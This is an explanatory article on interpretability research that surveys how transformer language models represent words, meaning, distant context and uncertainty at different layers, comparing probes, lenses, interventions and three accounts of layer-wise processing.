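# Where language models represent word similarity, meaning, distant context and uncertainty across their layers

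## Layers, hidden states and what it means for a layer to encode something

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same internal design, from about a dozen layers in small models to eighty or more in large ones. A text passes through every layer before the model outputs a prediction. Researchers can record the numbers that leave each layer and study at what depth they can find the identity of a word, the meaning of a phrase, the contents of a paragraph several pages back, or uncertainty about what comes next.

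The layers of a language model are usually described as a hierarchy in which early layers process syntax, middle layers begin to handle meaning, and deeper layers integrate information more broadly. Bogdan (2025) summarises this view in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models* and notes that most layer-by-layer evidence comes from older models, often BERT, a transformer from 2019. Other work, such as *Mapping Clinical Doubt* (2025), concludes that later layers also encode uncertainty in language. *Mapping Clinical Doubt* reports that sensitivity to words of doubt increases steadily with depth in three models.

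This common picture contains two claims about late layers. The first is that they carry information from distant parts of the text, while earlier layers deal with words and local meaning. The second is that late layers carry uncertainty. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other, so each needs its own test. "Uncertainty" can also refer to different things. *Mapping Clinical Doubt* measured the effect of hedged wording in the input, which is different from the model's uncertainty about the next token.

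### One forward pass

A forward pass is a single run of the model from text to prediction. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words ("apple" might become "app" and "le"). An embedding table then gives each token a fixed vector (a list of numbers), so at this stage "bank" has the same vector in a text about rivers as in one about loans.

Each layer then updates every vector in two steps. The attention block moves information between positions. Each of its several attention heads computes a query for the current position, and a key and a value for every position the current one can draw on. In models that generate text, these are the current position and those before it. The match between the query and each key gives a score. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and these weights set how much of each value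 the head adds to the current position. The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to make it larger, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to its original size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes attention as mainly routing and combining information across positions, and feed-forward blocks as often transforming features and retrieving facts.

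Both blocks add their output to the existing vector and do not replace it. Write h(ℓ) for the vector of one token after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) for the output of the attention block and m(ℓ) for the output of the feed-forward block. Leaving aside the normalisation steps that rescale the vector before each block,

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

and therefore, counting from the embedding h(0),

h(ℓ) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ).

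Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. The value of this sum after a given layer is the hidden state at that layer. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds something that cancels it, so layer 20 can use what layer 3 added even if the sixteen layers in between did not use it.

After the last layer, L, the model normalises the hidden state once more, multiplies it by the output matrix W, which holds one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and applies a softmax:

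p = softmax( W · norm(h(L)) )

The result is a probability for every possible next token, which depends on the text only through the last hidden state at the last position. Both claims about late layers are therefore true by construction in a weak sense. Any distant passage that affects the prediction must also affect that vector, and the spread of the prediction is computed from it. The claims are informative only if they are about something that late layers have or do and earlier layers don't, which requires a more precise definition of "encode".

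### Four meanings of "encode"

The question of what counts as a representation predates language models. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation, and separates four properties of an internal state: it carries information, the information is useful for some goal, the format is usable, and the system actually uses it. For example, the retina's output carries information about an object's identity, but in a format that needs much further processing before it is usable. Some philosophers require actual use. One of Harding's three criteria, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), is that the system uses the information to perform its task.

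For questions about depth, "layer L encodes X" can mean any of the following:

1. X first appears at L. One can recover it from the hidden state after layer L but not from the hidden state before it.
2. X is most readable at L. A simple method recovers it more accurately there than at any other layer.
3. The output depends on X at L. Altering X in that hidden state changes the prediction.
4. X is written at L. The attention or feed-forward block of layer L adds X to the residual stream.

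A layer that writes X may or may not be the layer where X first appears or becomes easier to read. A later layer may write a second copy of X in another format after X has already appeared. X may also become easier to read without any block writing it, because a layer has removed other material that overlapped with it.

### Probes

A probe measures how well a property can be read from a layer's hidden states. Researchers run labelled texts through a frozen model, record the hidden states after each layer, and train a simple classifier, usually linear, to predict the label from each layer's states. Bogdan gave Llama-3.2-3B, a 28-layer model from Meta, two-word texts such as "An apple", recorded the activations at the object word, and trained classifiers at every layer to predict whether people describe the object as edible. The experiment covered 300 objects and 20 such properties. In a plot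 of accuracy against depth, the property first appears where the curve rises above chance and is most readable where the curve peaks.

Some of the accuracy may come from the probe itself, because a flexible classifier can learn patterns that have little to do with X. To guard against this, researchers can train the same probe on random labels and report how much better it does on the real ones. Barez and colleagues list this control task among the standards for such work, but it does not remove every confound. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe for grammatical category may rely on word identity, since particular words go with particular categories. The probe's accuracy would then show that the layer distinguishes words, but would reveal little about grammar.

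The most serious limitation of a probe is that it can recover information the model never uses. In one condition of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right answer on trials where the model had answered wrongly, with an accuracy of 0.739, 37 times the chance level. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the features a probe weights with those the model relies on. It breaks down a true/false probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a hidden state into many features, few of which are active at once. The features were ranked by their alignment with the probe and by their estimated influence on the model's behaviour, and the two rankings overlapped by only about 12 per cent. Deleting features high on both rankings flipped up to 27 per cent of outputs, compared with 6 per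 cent for the same number of features that only the probe weighted and 1 per cent for random features.

### Similarity between hidden states

Similarity measures need no labels. The simplest is the cosine similarity between a token's hidden state before and after a layer, where 1 means that the direction has not changed. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment, compare the relative positions of a set of inputs at two layers. A sharp fall in similarity marks a layer that changed the hidden state a lot, which can help locate where X is written.

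How far a layer turns the vector does not identify what the layer added. A layer can turn the vector sharply by adding material unrelated to X, or add X itself with hardly any turn. A more specific test is to probe the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks before they enter the sum, as Bogdan did. But in the two-word texts, the attention outputs carried information about the object even though there was no other meaningful word to attend to. Bogdan attributes this to the head's query, which partly reflects content already in the stream. A block whose output contains X may therefore be passing on information that was already there.

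### The logit lens

The logit lens measures readability of a particular kind, namely through the model's own output matrix. It applies the final step of the forward pass to an intermediate layer:

p(ℓ) = softmax( W · norm(h(ℓ)) )

This gives a next-token distribution at each layer ℓ, as if that layer were the last. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, applied it to 18 text models with between 124 million and 405 billion parameters. In one set of items, the models had to name the capital of a place whose largest city is not the capital, such as Illinois, where the capital is Springfield and the largest city is Chicago. In OLMo-2 13B, the intermediate layers on average favoured the largest city and the later layers the capital. The top-ranked token at one layer may therefore differ from the final output. *PatchLens* (2026) adds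 that later layers may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token.

The logit lens is least reliable in early layers, because the output matrix fits the format of the last hidden state and early hidden states may have a quite different format. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this mismatch representational drift. The usual remedy is the tuned lens, which first passes h(ℓ) through a learned linear correction for that layer, trained to bring the decoded distribution close to the final one. The two lenses give considerably different results. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), very common tokens dominate the top predictions of early layers under the tuned lens, while under the logit lens most of the top predictions fall outside the thousand most frequent tokens. The logit-lens result is probably due to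 the size of that second group, which contains tens of thousands of tokens, so a more or less arbitrary prediction would usually fall in it.

The tuned lens is trained to match the final output, so it can make an early layer look closer to the final answer than the layer's own computation warrants. Barez and colleagues also caution that it tends to skip intermediate steps. They describe a newer method by Gurnee and colleagues, the Jacobian lens, which estimates how an intermediate hidden state would influence later outputs. In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, its readings were most informative between roughly 38 and 92 per cent of the model's depth and noisy before that. None of these lenses shows that the model uses the information the lens decodes.

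### Interventions

To find out whether the output depends on X at a layer, one has to change X there and let the rest of the forward pass run. Removal is one version. If a probe has found that X lies along a direction w, researchers subtract that component,

h′ = h − ( (h · w) / (w · w) ) w

and observe whether the output changes. Patching is the other version. Researchers record part of the hidden state on a text that has property X and insert it into the run on a text that lacks it. If the output shifts towards X, the transplanted part was enough to carry the effect. Removal tests whether the model needs the information at that point, and patching tests whether the information suffices.

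Interventions can mislead too. If removing X leaves the output unchanged, the model may still use X, because another copy may exist elsewhere. The removal may also be incomplete, or damage other information that shares the direction. And if an intervention does change the output, that does not show what the altered vector contained. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that probes and interventions disagreed in image models that count objects. Patching the object tokens in middle layers changed the predicted count, although probes recovered little count information from them. In the final layer, probes read the count from the object tokens with high accuracy, but patching those tokens had no effect.

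### A worked example

A toy model with eight layers shows how this can happen. Suppose that the model must continue a text with "yes" or "no", and that an earlier sentence settles which. The hidden state at the last position has four coordinates: the embedding, general context, the feature (the answer, as +1 for yes or −1 for no) and an output coordinate. The output matrix gives "yes" a score equal to the output coordinate and "no" the negative of that score, while "the" always scores 2. For a text whose answer is yes, the layers do the following:

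- Layer 1 writes 3 units of general context.
- Layer 2 copies the answer from the earlier sentence and writes +1 on the feature coordinate.
- Layer 5 reads the feature coordinate and writes the same value on the output coordinate.
- Layer 7 adds three times the current output coordinate, which brings it to 4.
- The remaining layers write nothing.

| After layer | Hidden state | Similarity to previous layer | Probe accuracy for the feature | Top token under the logit lens | Final output after deleting the feature coordinate here |
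|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | – | 50% | the | yes |
| 1 | (1, 3, 0, 0) | 0.32 | 50% | the | yes |
| 2 | (1, 3, 1, 0) | 0.95 | 100% | the | the |
| 3 and 4 | (1, 3, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 100% | the | the |
| 5 | (1, 3, 1, 1) | 0.96 | 100% | the | yes |
| 6 | (1, 3, 1, 1) | 1.00 | 100% | the | yes |
| 7 | (1, 3, 1, 4) | 0.83 | 100% | yes | yes |
| 8 | (1, 3, 1, 4) | 1.00 | 100% | yes | yes |

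The four methods locate the answer in different layers, although each has worked correctly. Similarity singles out layer 1, which wrote nothing about the answer. The probe finds it equally well from layer 2 through layer 8; in a real model, noise would make one of those seven layers look best. Deleting the feature changes the output only if it is done after layer 2, 3 or 4, because layer 5 makes its own copy. The logit lens shows nothing until layer 7. A researcher who ran only the probe, and only on layer 8, might report that late layers encode the answer, although deleting the feature there has no effect.

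### Comparing models of different depth

Layer numbers are not directly comparable between models of different depths, but relative depth, the layer number divided by the total number of layers, provides a common scale. In the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B, Bogdan found that the relation between an object and a scene was most readable at layer 11, a relative depth of 11/28 = 0.39. In the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one of the regions where relations between items were most readable extended to layer 33, a similar relative depth of 33/80 = 0.41. In the toy model, similarity and the logit lens pick out layers at relative depths of 0.13 and 0.88.

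The scale rests on the assumption that a deeper model stretches the same division of work over more layers. A deeper model might instead finish the early work in the same number of layers as a small model and use the extra ones for something else, in which case the absolute layer number would be the better guide. The same choice arises in accounts that divide the stack into stages of inference. Some researchers also number the first layer 0, which makes a small difference.

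The position of a probe within a layer also matters. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, trained linear probes at eight points inside every layer, including the outputs of the normalisation steps, the attention block and parts of the feed-forward block. The language half of the study covered nine models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on 24 text-classification tasks in 31 languages, with more than 54,000 evaluations. The residual stream was never the best place to probe at any depth, including after the last layer, which is the standard choice. For eight of the nine models, the best place was the output of the normalisation step between attention and the feed-forward block, at an average depth of 60 per cent (about 70 per cent in the Qwen3 models and 50 per cent in Llama3 and Gemma3).

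The differences are moderate but consistent. For Qwen3 8B, average accuracy was 57.6 per cent at the end of the residual stream, 58.3 per cent in the residual stream at 60 per cent depth, and 61.1 per cent at the normalisation step at that same depth. Since normalisation only rescales the stream's contents, its advantage probably comes from format rather than extra content. The layer where something is "most readable" can therefore depend on which point inside each layer a researcher measures. Odonnat and colleagues were looking for features useful for other tasks, and their results do not show which information the models themselves use.

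### Level and gain

Most published curves show how accurately a probe recovers X from each layer. This accuracy, called the level, reflects everything that earlier layers left in the residual stream. Finding where information emerges therefore requires the gain, which is the change in level from one layer to the next. In the toy model, the level is 100 per cent at seven layers, but the gain is 50 percentage points at layer 2 and zero everywhere else.

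Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, made this comparison for seven BERT models, each with 12 layers and each trained on a different language. Their simplest measure is

gain(ℓ) = accuracy(ℓ) − accuracy(ℓ−1)

A second version gives the probe both layers at once and subtracts the accuracy of the earlier one, so that information lost between the layers does not hide information gained. The two versions produced much the same pattern. One task was to predict the position of a word's syntactic parent, the word it grammatically depends on. The level peaked at layer 6.1 on average, while the largest gain came at layer 2.1. The first three layers supplied about 67 per cent of the total gain on this task and about 76 per cent on predicting parts of speech. The level curves alone would suggest that syntax is encoded in the middle of the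 network, but most of the gain occurs near the bottom.

The same distinction applies to distant context and to uncertainty. If a probe on layer 25 recovers a fact from three pages earlier, an attention head in that layer may have brought it in, or the fact may have been present in the residual stream since layer 10. Only the gain, or an intervention on particular heads, can tell these cases apart.

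But gains are less stable than levels. For words that carried their most frequent part-of-speech tag, layer 1 contributed nothing to predicting the tag in the German model but 44 per cent in the Finnish one. Kunz and Kuhlmann did not attribute such differences to the languages, because the models also differed in training data and other details. They also warned that information can skip layers through the residual connections. If information became readable, faded and became readable again at a higher layer, each return would count as a new gain, even though no new information had entered the model.

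## Three accounts of how work is divided across layers

Researchers have proposed three general accounts of what a language model does at different depths. In the oldest, the layers form a hierarchy that runs from the surface form of a text through syntax to meaning. Another divides the layers into four stages of inference, the last two of which turn meaning into a prediction. The most recent focuses on the middle layers, where the model seems to compress and reorganise a text before working towards an output. The accounts are based on different models and measurements, and they differ most about the late layers.

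### The hierarchy

Before neural networks became standard, language software usually processed text in a fixed order. Separate programs first labelled parts of speech and then analysed the grammar. Later programs identified names, who did what to whom, and which expressions referred to the same thing (coreference). *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) tested whether BERT goes through these steps in the same order, even though it wasn't trained to follow them.

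The researchers froze BERT and trained probes on eight labelling tasks. Each probe received only BERT's vectors for one or two marked stretches of text and had to predict a label, such as a word's part of speech or the relation between two phrases. Any information it used about the rest of the sentence therefore had to come from those vectors.

Tenney and colleagues located each task in two ways. For one measure, the probe read a weighted average of all layers,

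h = γ · ( s(0) h(0) + s(1) h(1) + … + s(L) h(L) )

where γ is a scaling factor and the weights s(ℓ) are positive and sum to one. Training sets these weights along with the rest of the probe. The average layer number under the weights, Σ ℓ · s(ℓ), indicates how high in the stack the probe found its most useful material. The other measure was the gain from each layer, as in Kunz and Kuhlmann's later work, but each probe kept access to all the lower layers, so information that faded and then returned did not count twice.

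In the 24-layer BERT-large, both measures placed parts of speech first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. The 12-layer BERT-base showed the same order at similar relative depths, which supports using relative depth to compare models, at least for these two from the same family.

The measures agreed less well about which layers mattered most. For many tasks the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy examples that a probe can guess from shallow cues. Meaning was also less concentrated in the top layers than the order suggests. On two semantic tasks, one of them classifying the relation between two nouns, the weights were almost uniform and accuracy improved gradually across nearly all layers.

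Individual sentences could also depart from this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes at first labelled Toronto a city. In higher layers, after they had classified it as the target of "smoked", they relabelled it an organisation (a sports team).

*What Does BERT Learn about the Structure of Language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019) described BERT as a hierarchy with surface features at the bottom, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. It also found that BERT needs deeper layers to match a subject with its verb when the two are far apart. This is the closest either study came to testing distant context, but a subject and its verb are in the same sentence. Neither study tested whether the top layers integrate whole passages.

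Tenney and colleagues cautioned that they had examined only one kind of model, and BERT may not be representative of today's text generators. BERT is trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, while a generator is trained to predict the next token from the text before it. One of the test sentences began "china today blacked out a cnn interview". In BERT's lower layers, the probes classified "today" as a date, and in higher layers as part of the name of a television network. BERT can make this revision at the word itself because the vector for "today" receives information from the words that follow. A generator's vector for "today" doesn't receive that information, so the new reading would have to appear at a later position, and a probe on "today" would miss it.

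The late layers also serve a different purpose in a generator than in BERT. BERT predicts a hidden word at that word's own position, while a generator predicts the word that comes next. Somewhere in a generator's layers, a vector about the current word therefore has to become a vector about the next one. The BERT results don't indicate where that would happen.

If the hierarchy still holds for models that generate text, information about particular words should decline with depth, information about meaning should build up towards the top layers, and information about distant context should appear last. None of the eight tasks tested uncertainty, so the hierarchy doesn't cover it.

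### Stages of inference

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, studied text generators and began with interventions instead of probes. They used four of OpenAI's GPT-2 models and four from Pythia, a family of open models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. In each model they either deleted one layer at a time, so that the residual stream passed unchanged from the layer below to the layer above, or swapped two neighbouring layers. They compared the output with that of the intact model on a sample of one million tokens.

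The altered models kept between 72 and 95 per cent of the original top predictions without retraining, and models with more layers were more robust. Deleting or moving the first layer, however, ruined the prediction and spread the probability over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia, but GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions. In the middle of the stack, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one.

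The middle layers seem to make additions to the residual stream that work in either order. If each layer depended on the exact output of the layer below, as in a pipeline, swapping adjacent layers would have broken the computation. But the swaps moved each layer by only one place, so broad regions of the stack could still follow a fixed order. Lad and colleagues propose four such regions.

Detokenization happens in the earliest layers, where the model joins neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention heads there give more of their attention to the previous five tokens than later heads do. In layer 2 of Pythia-2.8B, one head moves information from the earlier tokens of a four-token word to its last token.

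During feature engineering, which continues to about the middle of the stack, the model builds up information about entities, facts and context. The logit lens shows little progress towards predicting the next token in these layers. Much of the evidence for this stage comes from other researchers' probing and patching studies, which found, for example, that interventions on sentiment and truth work best in these layers.

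Prediction ensembling starts roughly halfway through the layers, where the logit-lens distribution begins to move towards the final one. Lad and colleagues measured the distance between the two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The distance starts to shrink where prediction neurons appear. These are units in the feed-forward blocks that raise the probability of particular tokens, and they are most numerous at about 85 per cent of the depth. The stage is called "ensembling" because many of these neurons contribute to one prediction. In a test of whether the next token was the ending "-ing", probes that read several of them together outperformed probes that read only one.

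Residual sharpening happens in the last few layers. Suppression neurons, which lower the probability of particular tokens, outnumber prediction neurons there, and the feed-forward blocks make their largest additions to the residual stream. In some Pythia models, the logit-lens entropy rises in the final layers, so the distribution becomes less sharp despite the stage's name. Lad and colleagues interpret this as a correction of overconfident predictions.

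They present this as a hypothesis. The boundaries between stages are fuzzy, several stages can occur at once, and averages over many tokens may hide differences in how the models process particular kinds of token. The models they studied, which included Microsoft's Phi family for some measurements, have at most 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Because deleting a layer does not show what it contributed, the descriptions of the stages rest more on the attention, neuron and lens measurements than on the deletions.

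On this account, the model assembles words in the early layers and accumulates meaning until about the middle. The residual stream then shifts towards representing the next token. Uncertainty about that token develops in the second half, with large corrections at the very end. The account is less specific about where distant context enters. If early attention is mostly local, most of that context must arrive later, but it could arrive in either the middle or the last layers.

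### Compression and re-expansion

Search engines and classifiers often represent a whole text as a single vector, called an embedding, which is usually taken from the last layer. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested every layer on 32 tasks that involve classifying, clustering or ranking texts using only their embeddings. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last. The average advantage ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points depending on the model, and the best layer was often near the middle. These tasks compare whole texts, so they don't measure how well the middle layers represent single words.

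To explain the result, Skean and colleagues measured how widely the tokens of one text spread out in the space of hidden states. Suppose that the rows of a matrix Z are the hidden states of a text's tokens after a given layer. The matrix K = ZZᵀ then contains the dot product of every pair of tokens, and its eigenvalues λ show how much of the tokens' total squared length lies along each independent direction. Dividing each eigenvalue by the sum of all of them gives a share p, and the prompt entropy is

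S = − Σ p(i) log p(i)

If a text has eight tokens and all their vectors point the same way, the entropy is 0. If the eight vectors are equally long and at right angles to one another, the entropy is at its maximum of log 8, or about 2.08.

In Pythia-410M, prompt entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers and rose again towards the output, a pattern that Skean and colleagues call a compression valley. The valley deepened during training and was more pronounced in larger Pythia models, up to 1 billion parameters. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout, with no such valley, which is further evidence that its layers are a poor guide to the layers of models that generate text. The same split appeared among image models. One that predicts patches of an image in sequence had a valley and gave its best results in the middle layers, while four trained in other ways improved steadily up to the last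 layer. The valley therefore seems to come from learning to predict what comes next, whether the data is text or images.

The meaning of the valley is less clear. Skean and colleagues suggest that the model discards non-local detail in the middle layers. But they also found that the path from one token's vector to the next becomes smoother there, which they took as a sign that the model captures longer-range patterns. Neither suggestion comes from a test of distant context. More compression is also not always better. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) reports that lower entropy in the intermediate layers of Llama 3 went with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (a correlation of −0.43). But in the Qwen 2.5 family, Skean and colleagues found higher entropy in the version trained for mathematical reasoning than in the base model.

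Entropy can also fall for a reason that has little to do with meaning. The formula uses squared lengths, so one very long vector can dominate the result. If one of the eight perpendicular vectors becomes ten times longer than the other seven, which stay the same, the entropy falls from 2.08 to about 0.37.

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found an expansion in the middle layers, which looks like the opposite result. They took thousands of 20-token passages, recorded the hidden state of each passage's last token, and estimated the intrinsic dimension of the resulting cloud of points, which is the number of independent directions needed to describe the cloud locally. For example, a crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, although it occupies three-dimensional space.

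The estimate relies on distances between neighbours. In a cloud with d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows in proportion to r to the power d. A point's 2k-th nearest neighbour is therefore farther away than its k-th by a factor of about

2^(1/d)

which is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a surface and only 1.07 in ten dimensions. By measuring these ratios, one can work back to d.

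Cheng and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension of hidden states in five text-generating models with 32 layers each. The dimension was on the order of ten, although each hidden state has 4,096 coordinates. It peaked between about layers 6 and 20 in four of the models, and between layers 17 and 23 in the fifth, Meta's OPT. When the researchers shuffled the words, the dimension stayed low at every layer, and untrained models had no peak. The peak thus depends on learned processing of coherent language. It also tends to start earlier in models that predict text better.

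Probes' accuracy at detecting which words a passage contains fell as the dimension rose, then recovered after the peak. Their accuracy at spotting two swapped words or a word that did not fit the sense reached roughly its maximum within the peak, then stayed level. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model completes its first full analysis of the text at the peak, and that word-level information returns afterwards as the model prepares its output. Valeriani and colleagues had earlier placed meaning in the low-dimensional valley after the peak. The two groups may disagree partly because Valeriani and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of a text and used a different kind of probe.

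The passages were only 20 tokens long in the main experiment and 128 in a check on two models, so they cannot show where a model brings in text from several pages back. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a hint about dependencies within a sentence. The researchers found the peak again in six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, then compared pairs of sentences built from nearly the same words. Sentences with clauses nested using "that" had a higher dimension than sentences with clauses joined by "and", from around the peak onwards. But sentences in which a clause separates the subject from its verb, such as "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting", had a higher dimension than their uninterrupted counterparts only up to about the peak. After that the difference disappeared, and in four of the six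 models it reversed.

We would not expect this under a strict hierarchy, in which only higher layers handle longer dependencies. Still, only four words separate "potters" from "were", and a higher dimension does not show that the model has connected the two.

In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) interpret the peak as the point where a model switches from composing meaning to predicting words. They used functional MRI recordings, which track brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, of three people listening to 20 hours of podcast stories. For each layer of three OPT models and one Pythia model, they trained a linear map from the hidden states to the recordings. Layers with a higher intrinsic dimension predicted brain activity better, and the correlation between intrinsic dimension and prediction accuracy averaged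 between 0.85 and 0.96, depending on the model.

Cheng and Antonello also used the tuned lens to measure how well each layer could predict the next token. In OPT-1.3B, layer 17 of 24 best matched brain activity, and prediction error began to drop steeply at the same layer. They infer that an early phase builds a rich description of the text and a later phase narrows it down to a prediction, losing some of that richness.

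The brain data support this only indirectly. They show that something in the middle layers varies with human brain activity, but Cheng and Antonello acknowledge that such a match cannot establish a mechanism. Most of the evidence for a change of phase comes from the tuned lens. The change was more gradual in Pythia, where the peak came at layer 13 of 32, a relative depth of 0.41, compared with 0.71 in OPT-1.3B. Composition evidently does not end at a fixed relative depth.

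### Where the accounts overlap and where they conflict

The compression valley and the dimension peak can occur in the same layer because they describe different sets of points. Prompt entropy is computed from the tokens within one text, while Cheng and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension across the last tokens of many texts. If all the tokens within each text pointed in nearly the same direction, and that direction varied from text to text in many independent ways, the layer would have low prompt entropy and high intrinsic dimension.

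The stages-of-inference account and the two-phase account of the peak largely describe the same curve in different terms. The feature engineering stage corresponds to the composition phase, and the ensembling and sharpening stages correspond to the prediction phase. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both groups of researchers used a lens to locate the change from composition to prediction, and a lens can miss a prediction that the model already represents in another format.

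The hierarchy account conflicts with the other two mainly over the late layers of generators. If meaning kept building up through the last layer, that layer should give the best embeddings, and information about particular words should not return. Skean et al. and Cheng et al. found otherwise. But the probes for syntax and meaning stayed accurate after the dimension peak, so the late layers still hold meaning, though they appear not to add much.

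The studies behind the three accounts did not directly test long passages or a model's uncertainty about its own answers, so we have to infer what each account predicts for them. If the model has fully analysed the text by the dimension peak, it should have incorporated the relevant distant material by then. If a model represents the likely correctness of an answer in the way it represents truth or sentiment, that information should be readable from the middle layers onwards. In the table, an asterisk marks predictions that go beyond what the original studies measured.

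| Kind of information | Hierarchy | Stages of inference | Compression and re-expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical information | Strongest in early layers, then declines | Current word assembled early; next word emerges in the second half | Falls in the middle, rises again towards the output |
| Meaning | Builds up to the top | Builds up to about the middle, then feeds the prediction | Complete by the dimension peak; later layers keep it but add little |
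| Distant context | Arrives last, in the upper layers* | Arrives after the early layers, perhaps in the middle* | In place by the dimension peak* |
| Uncertainty about the next token | No prediction | Takes shape in the second half, with corrections in the last layers | Takes shape after the dimension peak* |
| Uncertainty about whether an answer is correct | No prediction | Readable from the middle onwards* | Readable from the dimension peak onwards* |

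## Word identity and word similarity across layers

The three accounts differ on whether information about particular words keeps declining in the later layers or increases again towards the output. The evidence differs depending on what "lexical information" means. Token identity is which token is at a position, for example whether the word there is "sofa". Word resemblance is which other words have similar hidden states, such as whether "sofa" is closer to "couch" than to "soda". Lexical overlap is the extent to which shared words make two sentences look alike, even when they mean different things, as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog".

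A layer can represent word identity well and word similarity badly, or the reverse. In the embedding table, token identity is perfectly recoverable, but the vector for "bank" is close to the same words regardless of context. In later layers, the representations of two sentences may stay close because the sentences share words, even though those words are hard to identify with a probe.

### How a model joins the pieces of a word

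Many words reach the model in pieces, and according to Lad and colleagues, the earliest layers join them. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how this happens. They split English words that a tokenizer stores as single tokens, so that "poor" became "po" and "or". They compared the hidden state of the last piece with that of the intact word at the second-to-last layer. A high cosine similarity, which they call canonicity, means the model has rebuilt the word.

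In Meta's Llama-2-7B, the fifth of the splits with the highest canonicity led to the same top prediction as the intact word 78 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the lowest fifth. In a typical failure, "advanced" is split into "advance" and "d", and the model predicts endings such as "raft" and "iet", as if "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

Busigin and Pinter paired successful and failed splits that shared a piece to find the responsible parts of the model. For example, the split "po" + "or" works (canonicity 0.91) and "err" + "or" does not (0.48). Both end in the same piece, so the difference must come from the first piece, and only attention can carry it to the last position. They copied the output of one block from the successful run into the failed run and measured how much of the gap this closed. Copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting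 from 0) closed 53 per cent of the gap, while copying any earlier component had no effect.

Other pairs, such as "folder" and "food", shared the first piece, "fo". For these pairs, the same attention output closed only 1 per cent of the gap, and the output of layer 1's feed-forward block closed 53 per cent. Attention therefore brings in a signal about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward block combines it with the piece already at that position.

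Three heads carry most of the attention signal, and their output points only slightly towards the intact word's embedding (a cosine of 0.053), so the signal is not the finished word. The feed-forward block also doesn't seem to look up a stored word once the right pieces are present. When Busigin and Pinter scaled the block's output from zero to its normal size, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95, without the jump expected from a lookup. As a control, they repeated the attention test on ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", where it closed 6 per cent of the gap, compared with 51 per cent for split words on the same measure.

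Words split into more pieces need more layers, because the middle pieces pass the signal along. The table gives, for each of the twelve models, the first layer (counting from 0) by which the last position's hidden state had closed at least 80 per cent of the gap.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Position encoding | Words in two pieces | Words in four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 410M | 24 | Rotary | 3 | 6 |
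| Pythia-1B | 1.0B | 16 | Rotary | 3 | 6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.6B | 26 | Rotary | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-J-6B | 6.0B | 28 | Rotary | 1 | 5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9B | 32 | Rotary | 3 | 6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 7.0B | 32 | Rotary | 2 | 5 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 7.1B | 30 | ALiBi | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774M | 36 | Learned | 7 | 15 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 1.3B | 24 | Learned | 5 | 11 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.3B | 24 | Learned | 7 | 11 |
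| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 48 | Learned | 7 | 17 |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.7B | 32 | Learned | 10 | 14 |

The number of layers a model needs for a word split into several tokens varies with its position encoding, the way a transformer tracks word order. Older models add a learned vector for each absolute position in the text to the token's embedding. Rotary encoding rotates queries and keys so that their match depends on the distance between two tokens, and ALiBi lowers the attention score in proportion to that distance. Pythia-6.9B, which uses rotary encoding, needs three layers for a two-token word, while OPT-6.7B, which uses learned absolute positions, needs ten, although the two models have the same number of layers and nearly the same number of parameters.

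The three Pythia models differ in size, with 16, 24 and 32 layers, but all reach the threshold at layer 3 for two pieces and layer 6 for four. Absolute layer number therefore describes this early processing better than relative depth does.

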